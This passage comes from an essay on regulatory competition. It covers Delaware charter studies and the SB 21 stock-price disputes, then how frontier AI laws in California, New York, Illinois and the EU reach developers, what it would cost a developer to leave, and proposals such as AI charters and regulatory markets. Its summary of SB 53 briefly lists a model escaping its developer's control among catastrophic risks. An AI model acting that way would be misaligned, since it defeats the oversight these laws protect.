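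Romano and Sanjai Bhagat answered that the 1985 study had sorted companies by their reasons for moving and found no significant difference in returns between the groups. If acquisition plans had caused the gains, the companies with such plans should have gained more. But Bebchuk and colleagues point out that Romano had sorted the companies partly by what they did the following year and by their answers to a questionnaire many years later, neither of which investors could have known at the time. Romano had also warned in 1985 that the categories might be too imprecise to reveal a real difference.

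After excluding companies that had released other important news at the same time, Heron and Lewellen found that shares fell when companies reincorporated to strengthen their takeover defences and rose when they reincorporated to limit directors' liability. An average across all reincorporations hides this difference. The result fits Bebchuk's theory that competition serves shareholders on some issues but fails them on takeovers.

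Both sides can accept that the average move raises a company's value by about 1%. Winter would expect this gain because managers have to please investors, and the critics would expect it because shareholders must approve a move and will usually reject one that makes them poorer. An event study of the earlier package of a faster court and a rule protecting the chief executive would show a gain of 0.5%, although the court alone would have added 1.5%. Event studies also miss good moves that boards refuse to propose, because there is no announcement to study.

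### The Delaware premium

In *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001), Robert Daines avoided the problem of announcements by comparing companies' q values from 1981 to 1996. He adjusted for size, industry, profitability, investment opportunities and the managers' own stakes. Over the whole period, Delaware companies were worth about 5% more than similar companies elsewhere. They were also more likely to receive takeover bids. Daines thought this was because Delaware put fewer obstacles in bidders' way, which would support Winter's argument if true. But he counted friendly and hostile bids together, and Bebchuk and colleagues cite later work by Subramanian that found no difference in hostile bids.

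The premium also varied a great deal, falling from 12% in 1986 to 5% in 1987 and rising from 4% in 1991 to 12% in 1992. Bebchuk and colleagues could think of no changes in Delaware law large enough to explain such swings. The state let companies limit directors' liability in 1986, but the measured premium then fell. Some of the variation may be chance, since single-year estimates are imprecise, and the figures for 1987 and 1991 were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

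In *The Disappearing Delaware Effect*, Subramanian reworked the analysis and found steadier but smaller premiums of 3% from 1991 to 1993 and 2% from 1994 to 1996. He found no significant premium in any year from 1997 to 2001. He suggested that three failed hostile bids had made investors realise how freely Delaware boards could refuse an offer. Bebchuk and colleagues were sceptical, because Delaware law had largely settled that question several years earlier.

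The premium may never have measured the effect of Delaware's law. Anyone who did take it as evidence that competition was working should have been troubled when it disappeared.

### Companies that choose Delaware

If a Delaware charter raised a company's value by 5%, it is hard to see why so many companies would turn it down when moving costs so little. Bebchuk and colleagues argue that these companies must differ from the ones that chose Delaware, perhaps because their managers are less able or care more about their own positions, and that difference alone could explain the gap in value. For example, ambitious managers may be more likely to hire New York law firms, which may favour Delaware. Bebchuk and Cohen found that the company characteristics in their data, similar to those Daines had adjusted for, explained only 13% of the variation in whether companies chose Delaware.

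Daines had tried to rule this out with two tests. One compared only mature companies, on the theory that their quality when they first incorporated would no longer affect their value. The other adjusted for the prestige of the investment bank that first sold the company's shares, since the best banks can choose their clients. The premium remained in both tests. Bebchuk and colleagues answered that companies with equally prestigious banks had still chosen different states for some reason, and that neither test could account for companies that moved later.

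This objection shows that the companies may differ, but not that the difference affects their value. If a company incorporates in Delaware because its first lawyer happened to know Delaware law, and that lawyer's clients are no better run than anyone else's, it is reasonable to compare it with a company elsewhere. Evidence that lawyers' habits drive the choice could therefore support Daines's comparison. However, *Is There a Delaware Effect for Controlled Firms?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) explains that if better companies tend to choose Delaware, the measured premium is the most that Delaware law could be contributing.

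Later work hasn't settled whether the effect is even positive. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How State Competition for Corporate Charters Has Changed the Delaware Effect*, Anne Anderson, Jill Brown and Parveen Gupta describe sixteen years of data in which Delaware companies had higher q values than others. The effect became negative when they added companies chartered abroad and used fixed effects, which remove lasting differences between the groups in the data. They suggest that lawsuits, taxes and reporting requirements hold Delaware companies back. But many companies incorporate abroad to save tax, so their higher value may have little to do with corporate law.

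Comparisons with Nevada conflict as well. *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value* (Eldar, 2017) cites a study by Kate Litvak that found higher q values in Nevada than in Delaware, while Michal Barzuza and David Smith found the reverse. Another study, summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Delaware Incorporation Affect Firm Value?* (2015), found that investors demanded a lower return from companies chartered in their home states, which implies a higher valuation. The study acknowledged that local favouritism might explain part of the result.

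The two methods can give opposite results for the same law. An earlier paper by Daines, cited by Bebchuk and colleagues, found that share prices fell significantly when Massachusetts imposed staggered boards in 1990. Yet Daines and colleagues found that q rose, along with investment and patents. Perhaps investors expected the law to do harm and were wrong. An event study measures what investors believe when the news arrives, and they may know little about how a new law will work.

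### What mergers reveal

Robert Anderson and Jeffrey Manns designed their merger test to avoid some of these problems. *The Delaware Delusion* sorts mergers into four types by whether the target's assets change legal home, and predicts how the types should rank by gains if investors prefer Delaware law.

| Buyer | Target | What happens to the target's assets | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Another state | They come under Delaware law | Highest |
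| Delaware | Delaware | They stay under Delaware law | Second highest |
| Another state | Another state | They stay outside Delaware law | Second lowest |
| Another state | Delaware | They leave Delaware law | Lowest |

The second and third rows differ because investors would already have considered who might buy the target. If they value Delaware law, they should be relieved when a Delaware target stays there and a little disappointed when a target from elsewhere does not move there.

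Anderson and Manns examined more than 600 mergers of public companies from 2001 to 2011, each with a target worth at least $250 million including its debt. The combined gain of buyer and target was almost identical whether assets entered or left Delaware, and about the same when both companies were already there. If investors thought Delaware's law was worse, the gains should have been larger when assets left Delaware than when they entered.

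The design has an advantage over the older event studies. Ordinary reincorporations went overwhelmingly to Delaware, so researchers had few moves in the other direction for comparison, but roughly as many mergers move assets out of Delaware as into it. And since every case is a merger, any gain common to mergers should cancel out.

However, the test could miss a moderate effect because only the target's assets change their legal home. Suppose a $10 billion company buys a $1 billion company. If the law of the buyer's state makes the target worth 1% more, the merger adds $10 million in value. An ordinary 1% movement in the buyer's share price changes its value by $100 million. Averaging over hundreds of mergers reduces this noise, but even a 5% effect, as large as the one Daines reported, would add only $50 million in this example.

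### A leader's premium in a race to the bottom

Bebchuk and colleagues' most important objection would apply even if Daines were right about Delaware. On their theory, Delaware's courts and precedents should give firms incorporated there a small premium even if competition has made every state's law worse for shareholders.

A comparison between states can't detect harm that they all share. For example, British takeover rules forbid a board from using defensive tactics against a genuine bid without shareholder approval. No American state had offered companies a comparable rule when Bebchuk and colleagues wrote. If such a rule would raise the value of American companies by 3%, comparing Delaware with Ohio wouldn't reveal it.

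This makes the critics' theory difficult to test. It is consistent with a Delaware premium, and the premium's disappearance doesn't support it, since Delaware would also have no premium if every state had adopted equally good law. Still, the evidence weighs against Cary, who thought Delaware was leading the race and had especially bad law, because few of the studies up to 2002 found that investors valued companies less for moving there.

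A better test follows the same companies as their state changes its law, because they don't choose the timing and many don't want the change. Jonathan Karpoff and Paul Malatesta did this for 40 antitakeover statutes in 26 states. Share prices fell by an average of 0.29% on the day a newspaper first reported each proposal. This is evidence that the statutes hurt shareholders, although Romano would say that local companies lobbied for them and that competition for charters had little to do with it. That argument doesn't apply to SB 21, because Delaware's legislature passed it to stop companies from leaving.

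### How investors reacted to SB 21

*The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform* (Khoo and Tallarita, 2025) compares the share prices of the 1,000 largest Delaware companies with those of the 1,000 largest American companies chartered elsewhere. It looks at prices around 18 February 2025, the first trading day after legislators announced a bill that made it easier for controlling shareholders to do business with their own companies. After adjustments for size, profitability and debt, the Delaware companies' shares fell by an average of 1.4% relative to the others, a loss the paper estimates at roughly $700 billion.

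The losses were larger where insiders had more power. Among Delaware companies, Khoo and Tallarita found that each additional ten percentage points of votes held by the largest shareholder went with a further loss of 0.25%. Companies with two classes of stock lost about 2.3% more than those with one. After the announcement, actively managed funds reduced their holdings of Delaware companies compared with passive funds, which mostly follow an index.

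Khoo and Tallarita found little or no share price reaction in 2024 when the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that its strict approach to controlling shareholders covered all conflicted deals. SB 21's supporters argued that this approach was too strict and hurt investors as well as controlling shareholders. If it had been costing shareholders a lot, we would expect the ruling to have lowered share prices, unless investors already assumed the court would rule that way.

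In April 2025, Tiago Duarte-Silva and Aaron Dolgoff, economists at the consulting firm Charles River Associates, reported a different result in a CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* They compared Delaware companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with the index's other members. The two groups' returns did not differ significantly between 17 February, when the bill was introduced, and 26 March, just after the governor signed it. Delaware companies with two classes of stock also did no worse than those with one.

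The length of the period studied could explain much of the disagreement. Random movements in share prices accumulate, so a small effect is harder to see over five weeks than over a few days. Suppose the return of a typical S&P 500 company strays 3% from the market's over three days. Over the 27 trading days that Duarte-Silva and Dolgoff studied, it would stray about 9%, because random movement grows with the square root of time. About 68% of S&P 500 companies have Delaware charters, by Pacces's figure, so the comparison is between roughly 340 Delaware companies and 160 others. The standard error of the difference would be about 0.9%, so a true gap of 1.4% would probably not have been statistically significant.

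The longer period may also have included a recovery. Pacces notes that a December 2025 version of Khoo and Tallarita's paper shows some of the losses reversing after amendments from the state bar association made it clearer that the courts would still have a role. Pacces infers that investors had partly been reacting to uncertainty about how courts would apply the law. If so, 1.4% overstates the lasting harm, though investors may also have thought that the amendments improved the bill.

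The two studies also covered different companies. Roughly two-thirds of the 1,000 Delaware companies were not in the S&P 500. If the S&P 500 members lost nothing, the others would need to have lost about 2.1% on average to produce an overall average loss of 1.4%. This is possible if companies outside the index were more likely to have a powerful insider, because Khoo and Tallarita found the largest losses at companies with one.

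How a study weights its companies matters most for the $700 billion estimate. A 1.4% loss equals $700 billion only if the companies were together worth about $50 trillion, and a few hundred very large companies account for most of that value. If their share prices hardly fell, the simple average loss across all companies could still be 1.4% while the loss in dollars was far smaller. Duarte-Silva and Dolgoff gave each company in the S&P 500 equal weight, so their result doesn't measure the loss in dollars either.

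Khoo and Tallarita's study has another weakness that a larger sample can't fix. All the Delaware companies received the news on the same day. If investors were selling young technology companies that week, and Delaware charters more of them, its companies' share prices would have fallen more than others whatever the legislature did. Khoo and Tallarita report similar results with other periods and other adjustments for risk, which makes this explanation less likely. Duarte-Silva and Dolgoff made no adjustments for size or industry and acknowledged that their analysis was simple.

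Duarte-Silva and Dolgoff also suggested that SB 21 might not affect share prices because companies can easily move to another state. This is unconvincing for companies with a controlling shareholder, because only the board can propose a move and SB 21 helps the controlling shareholder. Khoo and Tallarita's evidence is stronger for these companies, because the losses follow the pattern you would expect from the law's content. The claim that Delaware companies as a whole lost $700 billion is much less well supported.

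No one seems to have replicated either study in 2026. The closest new work looks at companies that announced moves, mostly to Texas or Nevada. SMU Corporate Governance Initiative's *Cross-firm empirical evidence* (2026) reports an average abnormal return of −0.22% across 47 announcements, which is not statistically significant. With so few companies, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 1.1% or more.

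Its data also need more checking. The researchers first recorded a 37% fall for Sonoma Pharmaceuticals, but they had used the day the company announced a sale of new shares at a steep discount. It filed its plan to move to Nevada three days later, and the shares fell only 2.6%. Correcting that one date changed the average for all 47 companies by about 0.7 percentage points. The study's separate averages for Texas (−1.11%) and Nevada (−1.66%) are also hard to reconcile with its overall average of −0.22%, since those two groups include 44 of the 47 companies. The study is too weak to show whether investors like these moves.

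### Gains and losses outside the share price

Even a perfect measure of share prices would leave out the private benefits of managers and controlling shareholders. If SB 21 makes self-dealing easier, part of the fall in share prices reflects money that investors expect controlling shareholders to take from their companies. Other shareholders are still worse off, and Khoo and Tallarita set out to measure that loss. But we can't tell from the fall in price how much wealth the law destroyed and how much it transferred to controlling shareholders.

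Share prices are even weaker evidence of how a law affects people who own no shares. Romano thinks corporate law hardly affects them. If investors in 1895 expected a New Jersey charter to help competitors combine and raise their prices, an event study would have measured the shareholders' gain but not what customers lost by paying the higher prices. Similarly, a law that excused a frontier developer from paying for harm to the public could raise the developer's share price, but that price would not reflect the public's losses.

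## Whom AI safety laws reach and what it costs a developer to leave

Tesla escaped Delaware's corporate law by moving its charter to Texas. A frontier developer can't escape an AI safety law that way, because none of the main laws depends on where a company is chartered. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws. The European Union also regulates companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Its rules are a clear example of a market-access rule, which binds anyone who sells or offers a product in a territory, wherever the seller is based. The state laws work in much the same way, though their limits are less clear.

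### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The enacted text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

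A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. Before releasing a new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

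SB 53 lets developers choose their own risk thresholds and sets no maximum level of risk. The state can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so a developer can now be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3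 million for each later one.

The amended act, published by the New York State Senate, copies much of California's wording but is stricter in a few ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules, and large developers must register with it and pay its costs. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The office has already opened registration, and the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

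Illinois went further in mid-2026 by requiring developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. No other American jurisdiction requires this, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center.

### What the EU requires

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 2* covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Providers from outside the EU need an authorised representative there, according to Mondaq. These providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. All providers must document their models and have a policy for respecting copyright, with some exceptions for open models. Providers of the most capable models must also "continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks", as PPC Land reports.

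EU rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any of the state laws, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. For example, the EU covers large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights, which the state laws leave out.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for AI models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine their providers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million in Europe, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

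The EU amended the act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, described in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The amendment delayed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until 2027 or 2028, but did not change when enforcement against model providers begins. It also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

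### What a developer would have to move

The first three rows of this table assume that the developer continues to offer its models in the territory.

| What the developer does | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU model rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves its charter or headquarters | Law very likely still applies | Law still applies | Law still applies |
| Moves its staff | Law very likely still applies | Law still applies | Law still applies |
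| Moves its computing | Law very likely still applies | Law still applies | Law still applies |
| Stops offering its models there | Unclear | Law stops applying if the developer also builds and runs no models there | Law stops applying to new models |

California's column is less certain because SB 53 has no clause on its territorial reach. Read literally, it would bind a laboratory in Paris with no Californian customers. A court would probably require some connection to the state, but selling to Californians is a strong one. In 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. So a developer that moved from San Francisco to Austin and kept its Californian customers would probably still be subject to SB 53. It might have a better argument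 against reporting on models it used only internally in Texas.

The RAISE Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". To leave the law's reach, a developer would have to stop offering its models to New Yorkers and stop training and running them in the state.

The EU rules exempt research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company could therefore train a model in France, sell it only in the United States and have no obligations under the EU's model rules. But according to PPC Land's account of the Commission's guidelines, if another company builds the model into a product and sells that product in Europe, the original developer remains responsible for the model unless it has explicitly excluded the EU from distribution.

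### The exit calculation

Suppose a rule costs a developer $40 million a year to follow. If the rule applied only to companies chartered in the state that passed it, the developer could escape it by reincorporating elsewhere. If the lawyers, filings and shareholder vote cost $2 million, or $0.2 million a year over ten years, the developer would save almost $40 million a year and could keep all its customers.

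Now suppose the same rule applies to anyone who sells in the territory, where the developer earns $400 million a year before compliance costs. Leaving would save the developer the $40 million it spends on compliance but lose it the $400 million, so it would be $360 million a year worse off than if it stayed.

A developer will move its charter to escape a charter rule when complying costs more per year than moving, and will leave the territory to escape a market-access rule when complying costs more than the yearly profit it earns there. Here moving costs $0.2 million a year and the profit is $400 million a year, so the market-access rule could cost 2,000 times as much as the charter rule before the developer would leave.

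This exaggerates how easily companies leave a charter state, since a company leaving Delaware also gives up Delaware's courts and precedents. But the developer would still gain almost $30 million by leaving, even if losing them cost it $10 million a year.

*P* should be what the developer expects the market to be worth in the long run, because a developer may serve a market at a loss for years to win customers. A developer that earned only $20 million a year in a state would leave over this rule, but it would not leave California or the EU.

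*C* includes only the costs that the developer would save by leaving. If it already spends $35 million of the $40 million to comply with California's law, leaving New York would save only $5 million. New York copied California's definitions, which made its law cheaper to follow and gave developers less reason to leave. However, a developer that doesn't already pay for an audit could avoid the whole cost of Illinois's audit requirement by leaving Illinois.

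A developer could also stay and break the rule. At $1 million per violation, 39 violations a year in California would cost it less than the $40 million it would spend to comply. It would risk its reputation, and perhaps other lawsuits, but the penalty alone would not deter it. In the EU, the $600 million fine would exceed everything this developer earns there, so if it were determined not to comply, it would do better to leave. For California, weak penalties are probably a more serious problem than developers leaving.

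### When one market's rules spread

A large market's strict rules may spread to other places if developers can't afford to leave that market. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in his 1995 book *Trading Up*, in contrast to the "Delaware effect", a race to the bottom like the one Cary described. Carmakers had to meet California's strict emission limits to sell cars there, and the rest of the country later adopted similar limits. Vogel also explained that companies might support this because a carmaker that has already paid to meet the strict standard gains an advantage if its competitors have to meet it everywhere.

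Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, made a similar argument about the EU in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She thinks a territory can set standards for the rest of the world if it has a large market, a capable regulator and the political will to pass strict rules. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move, such as consumers, and it must be cheaper for companies to follow one standard everywhere than to make different versions. Corporate law doesn't meet the condition about movement, because a company can move its charter without losing customers.

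Whether AI safety rules would spread depends heavily on how much it costs to make different versions. Suppose the developer earns $5 billion a year worldwide, including the $400 million from the strict territory. A rule that delays releases or limits what a model can do lowers profit by some percentage wherever the developer applies it. Instead of applying the rule worldwide, the developer could spend $150 million a year to maintain a separate version for the strict territory.

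| Profit lost where the rule applies | Cost of applying it worldwide | Cost of a separate version | Cost of leaving | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $100m | $158m | $400m | Apply it worldwide |
| 5% | $250m | $170m | $400m | Make a separate version |
| 10% | $500m | $190m | $400m | Make a separate version |

Only the mild rule spreads to the whole world. If the developer couldn't make separate versions, the 5% rule would spread too, but the developer would leave the market rather than follow the 10% rule. So a rule's strictness can limit its influence, even in a market that developers would normally never give up.

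In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung point out that separate versions for different jurisdictions cost more if they have to diverge early in development. A rule about training data might require a second training run, which could be very expensive for a frontier model. A rule about labels or refusals is much cheaper to apply in one place, because the developer can add a filter for users there. Developers can also limit access to certain users. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered that non-US citizens lose access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

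Many of the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act have effects worldwide more or less automatically. People in Ohio and India can read a safety framework published for California, and a risk assessment of a model is useful wherever people use that model. However, the developer could still apply the resulting safeguards in only some places.

Other states have followed California. Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York then rewrote its law to match, and Illinois used the same definitions and core duties. The consultancy KPMG (2026) thinks the three laws could become a "de facto" national standard.

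But this is only partly the effect Vogel described. Illinois built on California's law, while New York weakened its own to match it. CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals failed and the more modest ones, which mirror what companies already do, became law. According to SB 53, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. So we can't tell from the spread of these laws whether states would copy a rule that cost developers a lot.

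### Shopping among countries

Vogel and Bradford's theory may be too optimistic if developers can move the activities that a strict government wants to regulate. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) argue that governments will use AI rules to promote their national interests and that companies will try to exploit or capture them. Governments and companies then have to trade off the risk of regulatory arbitrage, in which companies choose the places with the most convenient rules, against the risk of fragmentation, in which rules differ from place to place. Lancieri et al. expect countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules, but they think conflicting interests will also push countries towards isolation.

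An American corporation follows one state's law for its internal affairs, so it avoids fragmentation but can easily switch to another state's law. A frontier developer can't escape a market-access rule by moving its offices, but it may have to follow the rules of every place where it sells.

Market-access rules still leave some room for arbitrage. A developer can train its models in a country with permissive copyright law, such as Japan. The EU tried to prevent this by expecting anyone who sells a model in Europe to respect EU copyright law, wherever the model was trained. A developer can also release a model first where the rules are loosest and decide later whether to enter other markets. And it can use a model for a great deal of research inside the company without coming under the EU's model rules, as long as it never sells that model in Europe.

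Companies can sometimes choose their regulator even within a market they can't leave. Under EU privacy law, the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment usually takes the lead. Google, Meta and Apple have theirs in Ireland, and critics have long complained that the Irish authority is slow to act against them. Choosing a regulator this way is closer to choosing a charter state than to leaving a market. Developers can't do this under the EU's rules for AI models, because the Commission enforces those rules itself, wherever in the EU a developer is based.

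### What developers have withheld and where they build

Technology companies have repeatedly delayed or withheld AI products in Europe. Google offered its Bard chatbot in about 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, after the Irish privacy authority asked for more information. Apple announced in June 2024 that European competition law would delay Apple Intelligence features, which reached European iPhones about five months after American ones. Meta refused to license the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 model to companies and individuals based in the EU, after complaining that European regulation was unpredictable.

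None of these cases tests the AI Act's model rules, which didn't apply until August 2025, but they fit the exit calculation fairly well. Google and Apple earn a lot of money in Europe and came back within months. Meta gave Llama away free, so its *P* was small and it lost little by keeping the new versions out of Europe. This could be a problem for rules on freely available models, especially since a licence can't physically stop someone in Europe from downloading one.

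Meta has also refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, PPC Land reports. Meta kept its European business and is still bound by the AI Act, since the code is voluntary and is just one convenient way to demonstrate compliance.

The locations of data centres are poor evidence that developers are escaping safety rules. OpenAI and its partners built their first Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and xAI built its Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee. Both companies continued to serve customers in California and Europe, so building elsewhere gave them no protection from those governments' rules. Electricity, land and construction time better explain their choices. In November 2025, Anthropic announced $50 billion of data centres in Texas and New York, five months after New York's legislature had passed the original, stricter RAISE Act. A developer that already serves New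 Yorkers has little reason to avoid building there, because the act applies to it anyway.

### Threatening to leave

A company can gain from threatening to leave even if it would never do so. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then a draft. Within days he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. In June, *Time* reported that OpenAI had also lobbied European officials for changes to the act, some of which appeared in a later draft.

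OpenAI issued a similar warning in August 2024, when it wrote that California's SB 1047, a much stricter bill than SB 53, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it covered any company doing business in California, so companies couldn't avoid it by moving elsewhere. Wiener was right about the bill's reach, but Newsom vetoed it that September. Industry had strongly opposed the bill, and we can't tell how much the warning about people leaving contributed to the veto.

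Legislators may take such a warning seriously because they want the jobs and the tax revenue. Suppose a developer would have to spend $200 million to move its staff out of California, and would save none of the $40 million a year it spends complying with the law. Moving because of the law would be foolish, but the developer could put its next 1,000 employees in Austin at almost no extra cost, and California would lose the income tax they would have paid. The threat therefore gives the developer influence over the legislature, even though carrying it out wouldn't free the developer from the law.

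California's attorney general has bargained over location too. In 2025 OpenAI, which had begun as a charity, needed to avoid a legal challenge from the state to its restructuring plan. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that executives had discussed leaving California, but OpenAI denied planning to leave. When the attorney general agreed in October not to oppose the plan, he announced that OpenAI had promised to stay. The dispute concerned charity law, but it shows that a state can value a developer's presence enough to negotiate over it.

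Most of the lobbying over the state laws involved no threat to leave. Before SB 53 passed, several trade groups opposed it or demanded amendments, while Anthropic supported it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. CSIS reports that legislators amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require outside evaluation, then removed the requirement. New York's legislature dropped a similar requirement from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition.

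Lobbying and concern about local investment seem to weaken AI rules more than the fear that developers will leave. If that fear were the main cause, the weakest rules should be in small markets, which developers can most easily give up. Yet California's governor vetoed SB 1047 and the EU delayed its high-risk rules, although few developers could give up either market. The comparison is incomplete because the three states that have passed frontier AI laws are all large, and a small state that expected developers to withdraw might never pass one.

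## Proposals to let AI developers choose their regulator

A frontier developer can't avoid California's or Europe's safety rules without giving up its customers there. Several proposals would change this by letting companies choose their regulator and still sell everywhere. Two would let a company choose among governments, much as it chooses a charter state. The others would let it choose among government-licensed private bodies.

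### AI charters

In an August 2025 essay for the magazine Compact, Wesley Hodges and Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, proposed a plan openly modelled on corporate charters. The US Senate had just rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Hodges and Cochrane thought the moratorium would have stopped states from testing ideas and learning from failure, but they also wanted to offer companies a way to avoid complying with many different state laws.

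Under Hodges and Cochrane's plan, Congress would authorise both the federal government and the states to issue AI charters. Each government would set its own criteria on matters such as transparency, child safety, payment for content and ideological bias. A developer could seek a charter for one product or for a whole model, or decline and remain subject to every state's law. A developer that met the criteria would get some protection from civil lawsuits, and other states couldn't impose conflicting or stricter rules on the issues its charter covered. For example, if xAI chartered its Grok model in Texas, California would have to accept Texas's rules on those issues. Federal minimum protections would also apply, and Hodges and Cochrane think these protections would prevent a race to the bottom.

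The plan copies the most powerful feature of corporate charters, which is that one state's law follows the company into all the others. This would make it far cheaper to leave a strict regime. In the earlier example, a developer with a charter from a more lenient state could avoid the $40 million rule and keep the $400 million a year it earned in the strict territory. California's large market would then give the state little power over any subject that charters covered.

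The plan lacks corporate law's limit on what a charter governs. Hodges and Cochrane note that Delaware law applies to a company in other states only for certain internal affairs. Child safety and data handling aren't internal affairs, because they affect customers, and corporate law leaves protecting customers to other laws. Under the plan, Texas legislators would decide how well Grok must protect children in California, whose parents can't vote in Texas.

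Hodges and Cochrane also don't explain how a state would withdraw a charter, what would happen to a state that granted charters carelessly, or what a state would earn by granting them. The federal minimum is their only safeguard against a lax state, so the plan depends heavily on how strict Congress makes that minimum.

### Choosing a state's law by contract

Companies often specify in their contracts which state's law will govern a dispute, but courts sometimes refuse to apply that law if it conflicts with an important policy of their own state. *A Choice-of-Law Alternative to Federal Preemption of State Privacy Law* (Harper and Manne, American Enterprise Institute, 2024) proposes a federal statute that would make states honour these clauses on privacy matters. A company could then name Utah's privacy law, for example, in its terms of service and follow only that law nationwide.

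Harper and Manne expect this to make states compete to write the best privacy law, and companies compete for customers by offering the privacy they want. They think the results would show how much people value privacy compared with other things, and that some states might specialise in privacy law.

The proposal would work in much the same way for AI, and it would need no new agency or licence. Companies would choose freely among fifty states' laws, as they do with corporate law, but the customer's agreement would replace the shareholder vote. Nobody would remove a lax state from the market, so customers would have to avoid companies that had chosen its law, and most people accept terms of service without reading them. Small shareholders don't read corporate statutes either, but professional investors who do can lower the share price for everyone. Customers have no equivalent protection,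 although a company may improve its terms to keep the few customers who read them.

A contract also binds only the people who agree to it. If a chatbot's user has accepted Texas law, that law could govern a dispute over the user's own data. But if the user attacked a hospital with the chatbot's help, the contract wouldn't determine which law governs the hospital's claim, because the hospital never agreed to it. Choosing the law by contract therefore suits privacy much better than catastrophic risk.

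It is also unclear why states would compete. They would earn nothing when a company chose their privacy law, unless the statute let them charge a fee. Kahan and Kamar found that most states made little effort to attract charters when they had little to gain.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023) develops an idea from their earlier paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. They argue that governments can't turn broad goals into technical requirements fast enough to keep up with AI. The usual remedy is to leave the details to private standards bodies, but this lets people whom voters can't remove decide questions about fairness and acceptable risk. These bodies may not specify the details either. The main international standard for managing AI,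 for example, tells a company to set objectives and assess its systems against them, but leaves the technical choices to the company.

In a regulatory market, the government would decide what outcome it wants and license several private regulators that could show their methods achieve it. Every company in the industry would have to hire one of them, but could choose which one and switch later. The private regulator would write rules, monitor its clients and, with the government's authority, fine them. The government would keep auditing the results and revoke the licence of any regulator that no longer achieved the required outcome.

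Suppose a government allows self-driving cars at most two serious accidents per million miles. One private regulator sends inspectors to each company and charges $5 million a year. Another collects data from the cars, uses machine learning to detect dangerous driving, and charges $2 million. If both keep their clients within the limit, companies will move to the cheaper one. If its clients' accident rate then rises to three per million miles, that regulator will have to improve or leave the market.

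Hadfield and Clark's proposal lets companies choose and switch regulators, much as they can choose and switch the state that charters them, but the regulators don't compete over goals. A state that sells charters decides both what its law should achieve and how. In a regulatory market, the elected government sets the goals, private regulators decide how to meet them, and companies can't opt out. This protects against a race to the bottom much better than anything in the first two proposals, provided the government can tell whether private regulators are meeting its goals. That is easier to judge for car accidents than for catastrophes that have never happened.

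The plan also leaves other governments' laws in force. A private regulator could hold licences in many countries and adjust its service to each one's requirements, and countries could agree to accept one another's tests. But a government that wanted unusual outcomes might have to pay more for private regulation or do the work itself, so the market would still put some pressure on governments to seek similar outcomes.

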